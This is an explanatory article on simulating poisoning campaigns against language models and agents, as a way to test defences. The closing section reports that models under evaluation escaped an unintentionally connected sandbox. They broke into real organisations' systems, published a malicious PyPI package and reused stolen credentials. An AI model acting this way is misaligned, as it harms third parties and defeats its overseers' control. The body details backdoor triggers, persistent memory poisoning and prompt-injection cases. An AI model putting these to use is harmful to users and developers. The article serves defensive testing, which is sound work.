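# Simulating poisoning campaigns across training and deployment to test AI defences

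## What a poisoning campaign is and why it is simulated

A poisoning campaign is a planned series of attempts to corrupt an AI system through the material it learns from or reads. An attacker can publish web pages, contribute examples to a dataset or leave text where an AI agent will find it, then wait for developers or users to bring the material into the system, all without breaking into anything. Simulating a campaign means repeating these steps in a closed environment, with a harmless goal in place of the real one, to see which defences catch it.

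The targets are mostly large language models, which produce text, and agents, which are language models that can also browse the web, edit files and run commands. How attackers can poison such a system depends on how its developers built it and what it reads during use.

### Building a language model

A language model uses billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Training sets these weights in stages, and the US standards institute NIST (2025) describes a typical order in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

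In pretraining, the first stage, developers gather a huge amount of text, much of it from the public internet, and gradually adjust the model's weights so that it predicts the text more accurately. NIST cites an estimate that a model of 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens to make the best use of its computing budget. Nobody can read that much, so automatic filters do most of the selecting. Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue a text in almost any style but has not yet learned to behave as an assistant.

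Post-training teaches a model to give the kind of reply its developer wants. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example conversations containing such replies, a far smaller set than its pretraining data. In preference training, people compare two replies to the same request and mark the better one, and the model shifts toward the kind they prefer. Some developers train the model directly on these comparisons, while others use them to build a reward model, a second model that scores replies. Reinforcement learning then uses these scores: the model writes many replies, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. For programming and similar work, the score can come from an automatic check that the answer is correct.

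Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, count the data used at every stage as a possible way in for an attacker, but opinions differ on which stage is the most exposed. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, an introduction from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), regards fine-tuning sets as easier to influence because they are small and narrow. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, start from the opposite assumption, that companies usually curate post-training data in private, whereas anyone can put a page on the web. Both can be right, because a bad example counts for more in a small set, but an attacker's ability to add one depends on whether the developer writes the examples in-house or takes them from a large pool of contributors.

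### What a deployed system reads

Once a model is in use, its weights normally stay fixed until the next version, but its behaviour still varies with the text that accompanies each request. That text includes the developer's standing instructions and the user's question. Many systems also use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they search a retrieval store and add the relevant passages to the text before the model answers. The store may hold a company's manuals or part of the web. Agents also call tools, such as a browser or a calendar, and read the results. Some have a memory, where they save notes in one session and read them in later ones.

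Language models receive instructions and data through the same channel, and NIST traces many of the security problems of deployed systems to this fact. A sentence from a retrieved web page reaches the model as the same sort of text as the user's request, so the model may act on it. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by hiding instructions in content that the system will read while doing a task for someone else. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026), a paper on defences for agents, counts such an attack as successful when the user's request is innocent but the agent treats the outside content as authoritative and takes an unauthorised action.

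### A harmless example

Suppose a prankster wants AI assistants to recommend an invented brand of tea to anyone who mentions the invented town of Eastmere. The prankster publishes several hundred web pages about Eastmere, each of which names the town and later praises the tea. These pages are poison, which is material that an attacker plants so that an AI system trains on it, retrieves it or stores it.

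A crawler, a program that copies web pages in bulk, collects them. They pass the developer's filters and enter the pretraining text, where the poison rate (the share of the training data that is poison) is tiny. The model learns to associate Eastmere with tea. Post-training then teaches it to hold a conversation, but none of the examples involve Eastmere, so the association remains. The developer tests the finished model on mathematics, general knowledge and safety, gets good results and releases it. Months later, someone asks the model for train times to Eastmere and gets them, along with a recommendation for tea.

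The model now has a backdoor, a trained behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Here the trigger is the town's name, which users type of their own accord, so the prankster doesn't need to do anything more. An attacker can also pick a trigger that no one would type by accident, but must then get it into the model's input at the right moment. The choice of trigger can greatly affect how often an attack works. Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of a pretraining set and gave each test case 32 attempts. They measured the attack success rate, which is the share of test cases in which the attacker's goal was achieved. In their largest model, it was 92.7% with a trigger that occurs naturally in the victim's own requests and 10.5% with a rare one that the attacker has to plant.

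The prankster also has a quicker method, which needs only a single web page about Eastmere containing an instruction for AI assistants to mention the tea. An assistant that reads the page while searching for train times may comply, although its weights contain nothing about Eastmere. If it also saves a note that the user likes the tea, it can repeat the recommendation a week later, in a conversation where it doesn't read the page.

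### Poison in the weights and poison in the reading matter

NIST separates these routes by what the attacker controls. Controlling training data changes the model's weights, while controlling resources, meaning documents or web pages that the system takes in at runtime, changes only what the model reads. For a defender, the difference is clearest in the clean-up. Deleting the Eastmere pages ends the attack through search, apart from any notes in the assistant's memory, but does not repair the model that has already trained on them. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the closing account of a US intelligence research programme on hidden backdoors, describes completely removing a known backdoor without harming the model's normal performance as an unsolved scientific problem.

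To reproduce poison in the material a deployed system reads, a tester needs a copy of the system and a planted document. Reproducing poison in the weights takes more resources because it requires a training run. Testing whether that poison survives from pretraining to the finished product requires the whole sequence of training runs.

Sources differ on whether "poisoning" covers both training data and material retrieved during deployment. NIST reserves "data poisoning" for training and classifies indirect prompt injection separately, while Hershkovitz extends the term to retrieval sources. The wider sense is more useful for campaigns because poisoned material can move between deployment and training. Hershkovitz points out that an organisation may later fine-tune its model on the documents it has been retrieving, making a temporary contamination part of the weights. Contamination can also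 circulate without any training. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026), a study of systems that compile reports from web sources, describes a loop in which a report based on poisoned pages is published online and becomes a source for later searches.

### From single attacks to a campaign

One poisoned page is an attack. Several attacks form a campaign when they share a goal and use more than one entry point, usually with a delay between planting the poisoned material and its effect.

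The attacks in a poisoning campaign share a goal, which a list of the attacks would not show. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes two scenarios. In one, a single adversary poisons several post-training stages in turn, using the same trigger throughout. In the other, each stage has a different attacker, and none of them knows the others' data, budgets or aims. Only the first is a campaign, although both leave poison at several stages. A defence that works against scattered attackers may do worse against one who reuses the same trigger at every stage, so testers have to state which scenario they are reproducing.

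The entry points need not all be in training. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a realistic adversary who begins as an ordinary user with no inside knowledge, poisons a public web page, waits for a system to retrieve it, and uses the agent's resulting behaviour to gain further access. Each step makes the next one possible, which testing the steps separately would miss. Hershkovitz writes that modern adversaries increasingly combine entry points, for example an insider's access with poisoned web pages. But this is hard to reconcile with his statement elsewhere in the same primer that attacks on the training stages of deployed language models remain largely theoretical. For those models at least, combined campaigns are better treated as a threat to prepare for than as an observed trend.

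Delay is what makes campaigns awkward to test. A poisoned model can run for months or years before anything shows, Hershkovitz writes, and no clock sets it off: the behaviour waits for a condition, such as an input that turns up only in a crisis. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, finds the same separation in time at the deployment end and breaks the course of an attack into six stages:

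- insertion of the malicious content into a web page, document, memory entry or tool description
- exposure, when the agent comes across it
- interpretation, when the agent may take it for an instruction or for evidence
- activation, when it leads to an action
- persistence and spread, through memory, installed software or other agents
- detection, containment and recovery

A single-session test can cover little beyond the fourth stage. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) criticises two established agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent, for this limitation. Both plant hostile text and measure its effect within the same session, so they cannot detect poison that an agent writes to memory in one session and acts on in a later one.

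### The case for simulation

NIST lists only a handful of real poisoning incidents that defenders could learn from, including the 2016 attack on Microsoft's Tay chatbot, and they involve early systems that kept learning from new input after release. NIST considers poisoning difficult because it requires control over the training process. Hershkovitz instead stresses that the most effective attacks are designed to stay invisible. Known incidents cannot settle whether poisoning is rare or often undetected, because an undetected campaign would not be among them.

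Ordinary tests of a finished model can give a buyer no reason to suspect poisoning. Hu and colleagues trained models of three sizes from scratch, with and without poison, and put them through the same clean post-training. At the largest size, 4 billion parameters, the poisoned base models averaged 58.5% on a set of standard benchmarks, and the unpoisoned one scored 58.3%. After post-training, the models with the stronger form of poison wrote computer commands whose first token matched the reference answer in 67.2% of cases, against 64.6% for the clean model. The entire command matched in 11.5% of cases, against 11.9% for the clean model.

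To test for the backdoor itself, a tester has to know what to look for. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a small model that names capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong one. But when a certain short phrase precedes the question, the model agrees with the user's mistake. A tester couldn't learn the phrase from the model's ordinary answers and would have to guess it.

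The people running a simulation plant the poison themselves, so they know where it is and can check whether a detector is right. With real models of unknown history, no one could tell whether a detector that reported "clean" was correct. TrojAI is the largest worked example of such a simulation. Reese and colleagues report that the programme's test teams trained 19,264 models and put backdoors in roughly half of them. Research teams under contract wrote programs to tell the backdoored models from the clean ones and sent them to NIST as sealed software packages. NIST ran the packages on models that the researchers had never seen, inside virtual machines without a network connection. Handing over the test models would have been easier, but it would have let people solve cases by hand, and the programme was meant to produce automatic detectors.

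An answer key depends on clean controls, the unpoisoned models and untriggered inputs that show whether the poison caused the effect. Reese and colleagues found that models often develop weaknesses from false shortcuts in the training data, such as linking cows with grassy backgrounds, and that an attacker can potentially exploit these "natural trojans" just like planted ones. Without controls, a tester could mistake one for a successful attack. Hu and colleagues used both kinds of control. Their clean models never produced the attacker's command, with or without the trigger, and their poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of samples when the trigger was absent.

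A serious objection to simulation is that it contains only the attacks someone thought to include. TrojAI's results partly support this objection. Detection methods that worked on image models often failed on language models, and adapting them took the teams significant work. Large language models made up only 194 of the 19,264 models, about 1%, and Reese and colleagues describe them as an unsolved security challenge. A good score in one simulated setting is therefore weak evidence about another. It is still better evidence than a score on ordinary benchmarks, which barely changes when a model has a backdoor.

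### The search for a complete framework

TrojAI concentrated on finished models. It did not aim to reproduce how poison reaches a training set, or what an attacker does to the documents and memory of a system already in use. The INSS primer calls for simulations that would. Under the fifth of its seven research priorities, Hershkovitz writes that future frameworks "must model complex poisoning campaigns across both training and inference" (the use of a trained model). The passage singles out poison that enters through retrieval, and also calls for exercises for decision-makers. Its wording implies that Hershkovitz thought no existing framework met all these requirements in April 2026.

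In June 2026, a settled method for simulating poisoning campaigns was still far off. *AI Integrity* (2026), a policy paper published that month, urges the US government to fund regular exercises in which a red team, a group playing the attacker, tries to compromise AI systems at leading companies. But on the poisoning of pretraining data, it acknowledges that "we are uncertain how to red team such attacks".

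Research papers since April have supplied parts of a simulation framework, but none found so far provides a complete one, in which a single simulated attacker pursues one goal by poisoning the training data and then the deployed system's documents or memory. A company or an agency may have built one without publishing it. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) follows planted text from web pages through crawling and filtering, and measures how much ends up in training data. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* covers the later training stages. For deployed systems, *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* measures separately whether an agent writes poison to memory and whether it retrieves it afterwards. *MemoryDojo* (2026) plants poison in one tool result and tracks its influence over a series of later sessions, including sessions on unrelated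 kinds of work.

Hu and colleagues come closest to simulating a campaign across both training and deployment. They train a model on poisoned pretraining text, put it through clean post-training and run it as a working command-line agent, taking measurements at every stage. But their attacker poisons only the pretraining text. At deployment the attacker adds at most the trigger, with no poisoned document or memory to reinforce the backdoor.

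## Choosing the attacker, the route and the measures

There is no complete framework to copy, so a team that wants to simulate a campaign has to design its own. It should write the design down before anyone drafts a poisoned document or trains a model, because a team that settles the details later can end up choosing whatever happened to work. For example, if it runs 20 independent tests on a harmless model, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, it has a 64% chance of at least one apparent success.

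### The attacker on paper

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, the NIST taxonomy (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies attacks by learning method, by stage of the life cycle, and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. A campaign plan can describe the attacker under the same three headings, but it also needs entries for budget and patience because a campaign takes time and materials.

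The attacker's goal has to be something an observer can count. In a talk on the taxonomy, Vassilev lists three objectives: disrupting access to a model, making it give incorrect output, and learning private information. These are useful for sorting attacks but too broad to test. A tester can count how many times the assistant recommends the tea to someone who asked about Eastmere, but has nothing to count if the goal is only to "undermine trust in the assistant".

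An attacker's access is what they can write to and when, and their knowledge is what they understand about the target. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) uses the customary three levels. A black-box attacker can only send queries and see the answers, a grey-box attacker knows part of the design, and a white-box attacker knows the architecture and can reach the training data or the model. The white-box definition combines knowledge with access, but a campaign plan should treat them separately. An outsider may know from a developer's papers how it filters web pages but be unable to change the filter. A contractor who labels examples can poison the data without knowing anything about the architecture.

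The budget covers documents, accounts, money and attempts. It should include both the number of poisoned documents and the poison rate, because either figure alone can mislead. Hershkovitz writes that efficient attacks often need less than 5–10% of a dataset, but that a few hundred samples, sometimes under 0.001% of the total, can be enough in large models. Five per cent of a 10,000-example fine-tuning set is 500 examples, which one dishonest contributor could write, while the same share of a billion web pages is 50 million pages.

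Patience is how long the attacker will wait, and how many new versions of the model the poison must survive. A tester can simulate a six-month wait for free by moving a clock forward, but if the developer would have retrained the model in that time, the tester has to pay to retrain it too.

The plan also lists what the defender wants to protect. Foundjem and colleagues sort these assets into five layers: data, software, storage, systems and networks. Their data layer includes datasets, model parameters, source code and passwords. For an agent, the list should include whatever the agent can reach with its user's permissions, since a poisoned calendar entry matters more if the agent can also send email. The list should also name the logs defenders can see, because a blue team cannot notice unrecorded events.

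### Four routes

An attacker can combine training and deployment in four ways that need different tests.

The original Eastmere prank poisoned training data with a naturally occurring trigger. This route deserves a large share of the budget when an organisation trains on text that outsiders can write and its users often ask about subjects an attacker could guess, such as a product or a place. Hu and colleagues had far higher success with natural triggers, which strengthens the case. An organisation that only rents a finished model can't rerun the training, so it does better to ask the model many ordinary questions from its own line of work.

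An attacker who poisons training and relies on a trigger delivered at deployment has a harder job because they must also get the trigger in front of the model, perhaps in an email or on a web page. This gives defenders a second chance to stop the attack. The test is worth running when an agent reads text from strangers and a single activation could do serious damage. It takes less work once a team has tested natural triggers, because the training setup and the clean models already exist.

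A model can show trigger-dependent behaviour even if nobody poisoned its training data. *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems that the US non-profit MITRE maintains, includes a demonstration by Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe. The file that holds a model's weights can also hold the template that assembles the text sent to the model. The researchers left the weights unchanged and altered the template so that it added the attacker's instructions when the trigger appeared. They validated the attack on 18 models from seven families. A tester who finds a backdoor in a downloaded model should check the rest of the file before attributing it to training.

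An attacker can plant lasting poison in a deployed AI system without a training run. In ZombieAgent, another demonstration in MITRE's catalogue, the security company Radware sent an email containing hidden instructions to an inbox connected to ChatGPT. When the user later asked for help with the inbox, ChatGPT read the email and followed the instructions. Some of them changed its saved memories, so that it went on collecting sensitive information in later conversations. An organisation that uses AI without training it should usually test this kind of attack first, because the test is cheap enough to repeat hundreds of times and researchers have already shown the attack on a commercial product. A developer whose model thousands of companies build on has reason to test a poisoned model first, since it would reach every customer at once rather than starting with one person's inbox.

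The remaining route is poison that enters through deployment and returns in later training data, for example when an organisation fine-tunes a model on documents its assistant has been retrieving. Testing this route is worth funding only if the organisation reuses such material. Many organisations can check this cheaply by putting harmless marked documents in the retrieval store and looking for them in the next training set. If none appear, a second training run would add little to the test. If some do, the main thing to measure is whether defenders remove the poison before the next run starts.

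### What the existing frameworks record

MITRE provides the most detail on individual steps. The July 2026 edition of the catalogue has 16 tactics, which are the attacker's intermediate aims, such as gaining initial access or staying in the system. It divides these into techniques and labels each one by the kind of system it affects and by its maturity (feasible, demonstrated or realized). MITRE (2026) also now publishes monthly releases and lets users filter techniques by maturity, so a team can start from current threats instead of a list several years old.

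The catalogue gives training data poisoning the maturity label "realized", but that label covers the technique as a whole, across predictive AI as well as language models. It is therefore consistent with Hershkovitz's claim that attacks on the training of deployed language models are largely theoretical. The label is not evidence that someone has poisoned a language model in the way a particular simulation assumes.

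The tactics have fixed positions from 1 to 16, but an attack need not follow that order. In MITRE's case study of EchoLeak, a demonstrated attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an email enters the assistant's retrieval database under "persistence" (position 6) before Copilot reads it under "execution" (position 5). The case study preserves the true order because each of its 12 steps specifies the step it leads to.

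The entry gives only one date for the whole case, so a reader can't tell how long the email waited. Also, "leads to" doesn't mean "is necessary for". One step disguises the email as ordinary business text, and the next puts it into the database. But the database took in email automatically, so nothing in the record suggests that the disguise was needed for that. A defender who assumed it was might think that detecting disguised emails would keep all poison out of the database. MITRE has a separate tool, Attack Flow, for turning evidence from an incident into connected steps, and it is a more natural starting point for drawing these links.

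Vassilev and colleagues describe the attacker more consistently, so two teams that use their headings can tell whether they have tested the same kind of attacker. The life-cycle stage also puts attacks in a rough order, since training comes before deployment. But the headings describe one attack at a time, so they don't cover the delay between two attacks or whether the second would work without the first. The March 2025 edition appears to be the latest, although NIST (2025) planned to update the taxonomy annually.

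The model in the INSS primer is the simplest of the three and the easiest to explain to a decision-maker. Hershkovitz compares an AI system to a three-storey building, with data at the bottom, algorithms above it, and applications at the top, where outputs affect people's decisions. The model traces how a corrupted source could lead to a bad decision, which a purely technical catalogue can leave out. But the data storey contains both training sets and the sources a live system retrieves. It therefore includes an Eastmere page whether a crawler collects it for training or an assistant finds it in a search, although only training leaves poison in the weights. The model also does not record how long poison stays dormant, though Hershkovitz discusses dormant poison at length elsewhere in the primer.

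A team can take the attacker's description from NIST, the steps from MITRE and the eventual harm from INSS. It then has to give every step a date and state which earlier steps that step depends on.

### A completed campaign sheet

The example below extends the Eastmere prank. The defender is a fictional travel company that trains its own model on web pages. Its assistant can search the web and save notes about customers. The prankster first tries to poison the training data, then publishes a page aimed at the live assistant in case the poisoning fails. In the simulation, publishing a page means adding it to a closed copy of the web.

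| Entry | What the team writes |
|---|---|
| Goal | The assistant recommends the invented tea to a customer who asks about Eastmere and has not mentioned drinks |
| Routes | Training poison with a natural trigger, followed by deployment poison that persists in memory |
| Access | The attacker can publish web pages and use the public assistant, but cannot edit the company's data, weights or notes |
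| Knowledge | The attacker has read a public description of the company's filters and knows nothing about the model's architecture |
| Budget | 300 pages for training and one page for search |
| Patience | 12 months, including one new model release |
| Defender's assets | Training text, model weights, customers' notes and honest recommendations |
| What defenders can see | Crawler logs, search logs and the history of saved notes |
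| Step 1, month 0 | The attacker publishes 300 pages. Needs no earlier step |
| Step 2, month 2 | The crawler collects the pages and some pass the filters. Needs step 1 |
| Step 3, month 6 | The company trains on the surviving pages and releases the model. Needs step 2 |
| Step 4, month 7 | The attacker publishes a page with an instruction for assistants. Needs no earlier step |
| Step 5, month 8 | The assistant reads that page for a customer and saves a note about tea. Needs step 4 |
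| Step 6, one week later | The same customer asks about Eastmere in a new conversation, with web search switched off. Needs step 3 or step 5 to succeed |
| Test size | 200 different questions, 32 attempts at each, on three poisoned and three clean training runs |
| Correct detection | By month 12, the blue team identifies a planted page, the backdoor or the false note |

Because of the "or" in step 6, either the weights or the note could be responsible if the assistant recommends the tea. The team therefore needs four versions of the campaign: with both kinds of poison, with only the training pages, with only the instruction page, and with neither. They can then combine the stages' probabilities in later analysis without counting the same success twice.

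The sheet also prevents the mistake of assuming that a defence that blocks some steps has stopped the whole attack. If a filter removes all 300 training pages, it blocks steps 2 and 3 completely, but the prankster can still get the company to recommend the tea through steps 4 and 5.

### Defining the measures

Published results often use the same name for different measurements, so a plan should say exactly what it counts and what it divides by.

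| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Success per attempt | Successful attempts divided by all attempts, with the trigger present |
| Success over k attempts | Test cases with at least one success in k attempts, divided by all test cases |
| Activation on clean inputs | Attempts that show the attacker's behaviour divided by all attempts, with the trigger absent |
| Loss of ordinary capability | The clean model's score minus the poisoned model's score on the same ordinary tests |
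| Persistence | The success rate after a named event divided by the rate before it |
| Detection rate | Poisoned items that the defence flags, divided by all poisoned items |
| False-alarm rate | Clean items that the defence flags, divided by all clean items |
| Time to detection | Time from planting to the first correct alarm, and separately from first activation to that alarm |

Tests for activation on clean inputs should include near misses. Hershkovitz describes analysts checking that similar but incorrect inputs fail to set off a backdoor. For the tea campaign, that would mean asking about other small towns with similar names. If the tea turns up in those answers too, the attack is less precise than the attacker intended, and ordinary users are more likely to notice it.

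Effective attacks keep a model within about 1% of its original performance on clean data, according to Hershkovitz. A team needs a large test to detect a difference that small. On a 1,000-question test, a score of 58% has a margin of error of about three percentage points. The team should also measure how its defence affects an unpoisoned model, since Vassilev warns that accuracy and resistance to attack can't both be maximised.

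Saying that an attack persists means little without naming the event it survived. A backdoor might survive a restart of the agent but vanish after a day of fine-tuning. Hershkovitz reports that researchers call an attack resilient if it keeps a success rate above roughly 35–47% after fine-tuning, but this threshold shouldn't decide whether a defence passes. A drop in the success rate from 90% to 40% is a real improvement, but 40% would still be intolerable in a system that moves money. Attacks on agent memory need further measures, such as whether the agent saved the poison.

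A high detection rate can be misleading if the filter also flags many clean pages. Suppose the prankster's 300 pages are among 30 million, and a filter catches 90% of poisoned pages while wrongly flagging 1% of clean ones. It flags 270 poisoned pages and about 300,000 clean ones, so fewer than one flagged page in 1,000 is poisoned. The filter could still be useful if the developer can discard every flagged page, but it is nearly useless if people have to read them.

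Time to detection can also be misleading. Suppose a blue team faces ten campaigns, finds four of them after ten days on average, and has missed the other six when the exercise ends on day 90. Reporting "ten days" would make the team look better than it was, because that average leaves out the campaigns it missed. It is more accurate to report the share found by fixed dates, here 40% by day 90, and to state that the median time to detection is longer than 90 days.

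### Clean controls and repeated training

Every backdoor test needs two controls, an unpoisoned model given the trigger and the poisoned model run without it. The unpoisoned model is especially important when the attacker delivers the trigger, for example in an email, because the planted text can act as an ordinary indirect prompt injection on any model. Running the poisoned model without the trigger shows whether the behaviour has spread beyond the cases the attacker chose.

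The unpoisoned model has to be a fair comparison. If the poisoned model trained on 300 pages about Eastmere and the clean model's training data never mentions the town, differences between them could come from any exposure to Eastmere rather than from the poison. A better clean model trains on 300 pages that describe Eastmere but leave out the tea. For deployment-only poison, the fair comparison is the same system with a harmless document in place of the planted one.

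Controls also need the same number of attempts as the attack. Hu and colleagues report that their poisoned models produced the attacker's command without the trigger at most 0.06% of the time. At that rate, about 1.9% of test cases would show the command at least once in 32 independent attempts. Comparing the attack's success rate over 32 attempts with a control rate for single samples would therefore overstate the attack's effect.

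Training adds another source of chance. A random seed is a number that sets the model's starting weights, the order of its training data and other arbitrary choices. With a different seed, the same poison may have a stronger effect or none. Testing one trained model with 10,000 questions therefore gives a precise estimate for that model but little information about the next one a developer would train. A team has to repeat the training with different seeds to learn how well the attack works in general.

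Repeating training runs is expensive, and a few runs give weaker evidence than people might expect. If the backdoor fails to appear in three separate runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of runs in which it would appear is still 63%. Ten failures out of ten lower that limit to about 26%. For a large model, even three runs may be unaffordable. A sensible compromise is to repeat the whole experiment on small models, run it once on a large model, and report the large result as a single case.

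### How many attempts are enough

If every attempt has the same chance *p* of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If a behaviour has a 1% chance of appearing on each attempt, the chance that it appears at least once in 32 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99^32, or about 27.5%. A behaviour that looks negligible in a single test becomes a serious risk when an attacker can keep trying or when many users ask the same kind of question.

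The formula also helps in interpreting published results. If all of Hu and colleagues' test cases were equally vulnerable, their 92.7% success rate over 32 attempts with a natural trigger would mean about 7.9% per attempt, and their 10.5% with a planted trigger about 0.35%. These are lower limits for the average, because some cases are probably easier than others. At the other extreme, 92.7% of the cases might succeed every time and the rest never, which would make the rate per attempt 92.7% too. A team should publish both the rate per attempt and the rate over repeated attempts so that readers don't have to guess.

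Attempts are often far from independent. Suppose that one question in a hundred always produces the tea and the other 99 never do. The average success rate per attempt is still 1%, but 32 attempts at each question succeed on only 1% of questions, not 27.5%. By contrast, an attacker who learns from each failure is more likely to succeed on later attempts. Testers therefore have to specify in the plan whether the 32 attempts repeat one fixed attack or allow changes between tries.

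A test with no successes also leaves room for risk. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing nothing in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence. For 1,000 trials:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/1,000) ≈ 0.3%

If the tester sees no recommendations for the tea, dividing three by the number of trials gives an approximate 95% upper confidence limit on the true rate. For 1,000 trials, that limit is 0.3%. If customers ask the travel assistant about Eastmere 10,000 times a month, a rate of 0.3% would mean 30 recommendations for the tea.

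The campaign sheet lists 200 questions with 32 attempts each, or 6,400 attempts per model. If none succeeds, the upper limit on the success rate is 0.05% only if repeated attempts at the same question are independent. If each question always works or always fails, the attempts amount to 200 trials, and the limit is about 1.5%. The team would therefore learn more from adding questions than from repeating the same ones. The questions also have to resemble what customers ask, because running more trials doesn't correct for unrepresentative questions.

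### Mistakes by automated judges

Reading 6,400 answers for each of six models would be tedious, so teams often use an automated judge, usually another language model that marks each answer as a success or a failure. If real successes are rare, the judge's errors can outnumber them. A judge that wrongly marks 1% of harmless answers as successes would give a completely harmless model an apparent success rate of 1% per attempt. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one apparent success in 32 attempts is the same 27.5%.

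A judge can also miss successes. When a team knows both error rates, it can correct the estimate:

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (share of real successes recognised − false-positive rate)

Suppose the judge recognises 95% of real successes, wrongly counts 1% of innocent answers as successes, and reports a success rate of 1.94%. The corrected rate is (1.94% − 1%) / (95% − 1%), or 1%, so about half of the reported successes were mistakes. At such low rates, a small error in the false-positive rate can double the estimate or reduce it to zero.

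Where the goal allows it, a plain program is safer than a judge. The program can check whether the brand name appears in an answer, and people can decide whether the mention was a recommendation. If a judge is needed, it should receive the clean controls and attack cases mixed together, without labels. People should then check a random sample of its decisions, including the answers it marked as failures. To show at 95% confidence that the judge wrongly accepts no more than 0.3% of innocent answers, they need to check about 1,000 innocent answers and find no mistakes. If they plan to allow one mistake, they need to check about 1,600.

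## Keeping the simulated poison contained

On the campaign sheet, publishing a page means adding it to a closed copy of the web. If that copy has an unnoticed connection to the real web, the team carries out a real attack instead of a simulated one. A leak of the Eastmere pages would do little harm, but other simulations need poison that could hurt someone, such as false research data or an instruction to forward a person's email. Before the first run, the team has to decide where the poison may go, how to find every copy of it, and who can stop the run.

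### A closed environment

The safest environment has no internet connection. If the model runs on its developer's computers, the simulation needs one route out, to the service that runs the model, and a firewall should block everything else. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, asks outside testers to use this arrangement by default for cyber evaluations, which measure how well a model can break into computers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that testers should keep the model's access keys outside the environment and check the configuration before every evaluation.

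The simplest check is for a tester to try to reach the outside from the machine that the agent will use. The tester tries to request an outside web page, look up an outside address, install a public package and send an email. All four attempts should fail. These tests won't reveal a flaw that only a skilled attacker could exploit, so Anthropic also wants testers to have the model look for a way out beforehand, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox.

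The team then has to replace whatever the agent would normally find online. It can save copies of web pages, build a small search engine for them, and run a private package registry, a store from which computers download shared software. It also needs simulated email, calendars and payments. *MemoryDojo* uses simulated workspace, travel, banking and Slack environments, and resets them to a default state before each series of sessions. Without a reset, notes left from one run could poison later runs, including the clean controls.

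Invented companies can share a name with real ones, so addresses in the simulation should end in ".test" or ".invalid", which internet standards reserve so that nobody can register them.

The attacker's goal needs a harmless stand-in as well. The team can replace a command that deletes files with one that creates an empty file in a particular folder. This makes the test somewhat less accurate, because a model that refuses dangerous commands may carry out a harmless one. For a bank transfer, the team can avoid the problem with a payment tool that looks real to the agent but only records the request.

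### An inventory of the poison

Every poisoned item needs an entry in an inventory that the blue team can't see. The entry records who made the item, where each copy is, which models have trained on it and when the team will delete it. It also contains a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents, so anyone who later finds a suspicious file can check whether it is an exact copy. Changing even one letter changes the hash, so it won't match the plain text that a crawler extracts from a poisoned web page.

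A mark inside the text is more likely to survive. It could be a canary, a long random string that appears nowhere else, so a developer can search for it in its training data. But canaries can spoil an experiment if a model learns to associate them with the attacker's goal, or if a filter catches them instead of the poison. If the clean control pages contain canaries too, the canaries no longer distinguish poisoned pages from clean ones. The Eastmere pages don't need a canary, because the invented brand name is already easy to search for.

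The inventory also has to cover everything made from the poison, including model weights, search indexes, backups, agents' notes and reports that repeat false claims. Poisoned models need particular care because ordinary tests can't identify them. Someone who copies the wrong file could build a product on a poisoned model or use it as the clean control in the next experiment. The team should store poisoned weights separately, let only named people open them, and check the hash of every supposedly clean model before using it.

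When the work ends, the team deletes the poison but keeps the inventory, so it can recognise a copy that turns up years later. It should also delete poisoned weights rather than try to clean them for reuse, since the backdoor may survive cleaning. If other researchers may need to repeat the work, one person can keep a single encrypted copy until a fixed date.

### The sandbox that was connected to the internet

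In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during cyber evaluations that should have had no internet access. A poisoning simulation can rely on the same kind of sandbox. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the models had to retrieve secret information from a fictional network, and Anthropic had told them in the prompt that they had no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment.

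In one test, the fictional target shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the fictional company, found the real one and attacked it in four runs, gaining access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another test, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after concluding that the system was real.

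The incident most like poisoning involved Claude Mythos 5. The model found a document that told a fictional company's developers to install a package that didn't exist, so it published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was online for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company that automatically installs packages to scan them for malware. Removing the package didn't undo the damage, because the model had obtained the company's credentials and used them to reach more of its systems. A leaked poisoned dataset could similarly spread through automatic collectors before anyone looked at it.

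The earliest of these incidents dated from April, but Anthropic found them only in late July, when a similar disclosure by OpenAI prompted it to review 141,006 runs. The two affected organisations it had managed to contact hadn't noticed either. The incidents involved six of those runs, or about one in 23,500, so a reviewer who read 1,000 runs chosen at random would have had roughly a 4% chance of seeing one. In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January, in a set of transcripts that the review had missed. Spot checks are likely to miss leaks this rare, so a team needs to log the network traffic of every run and have a program check all of it.

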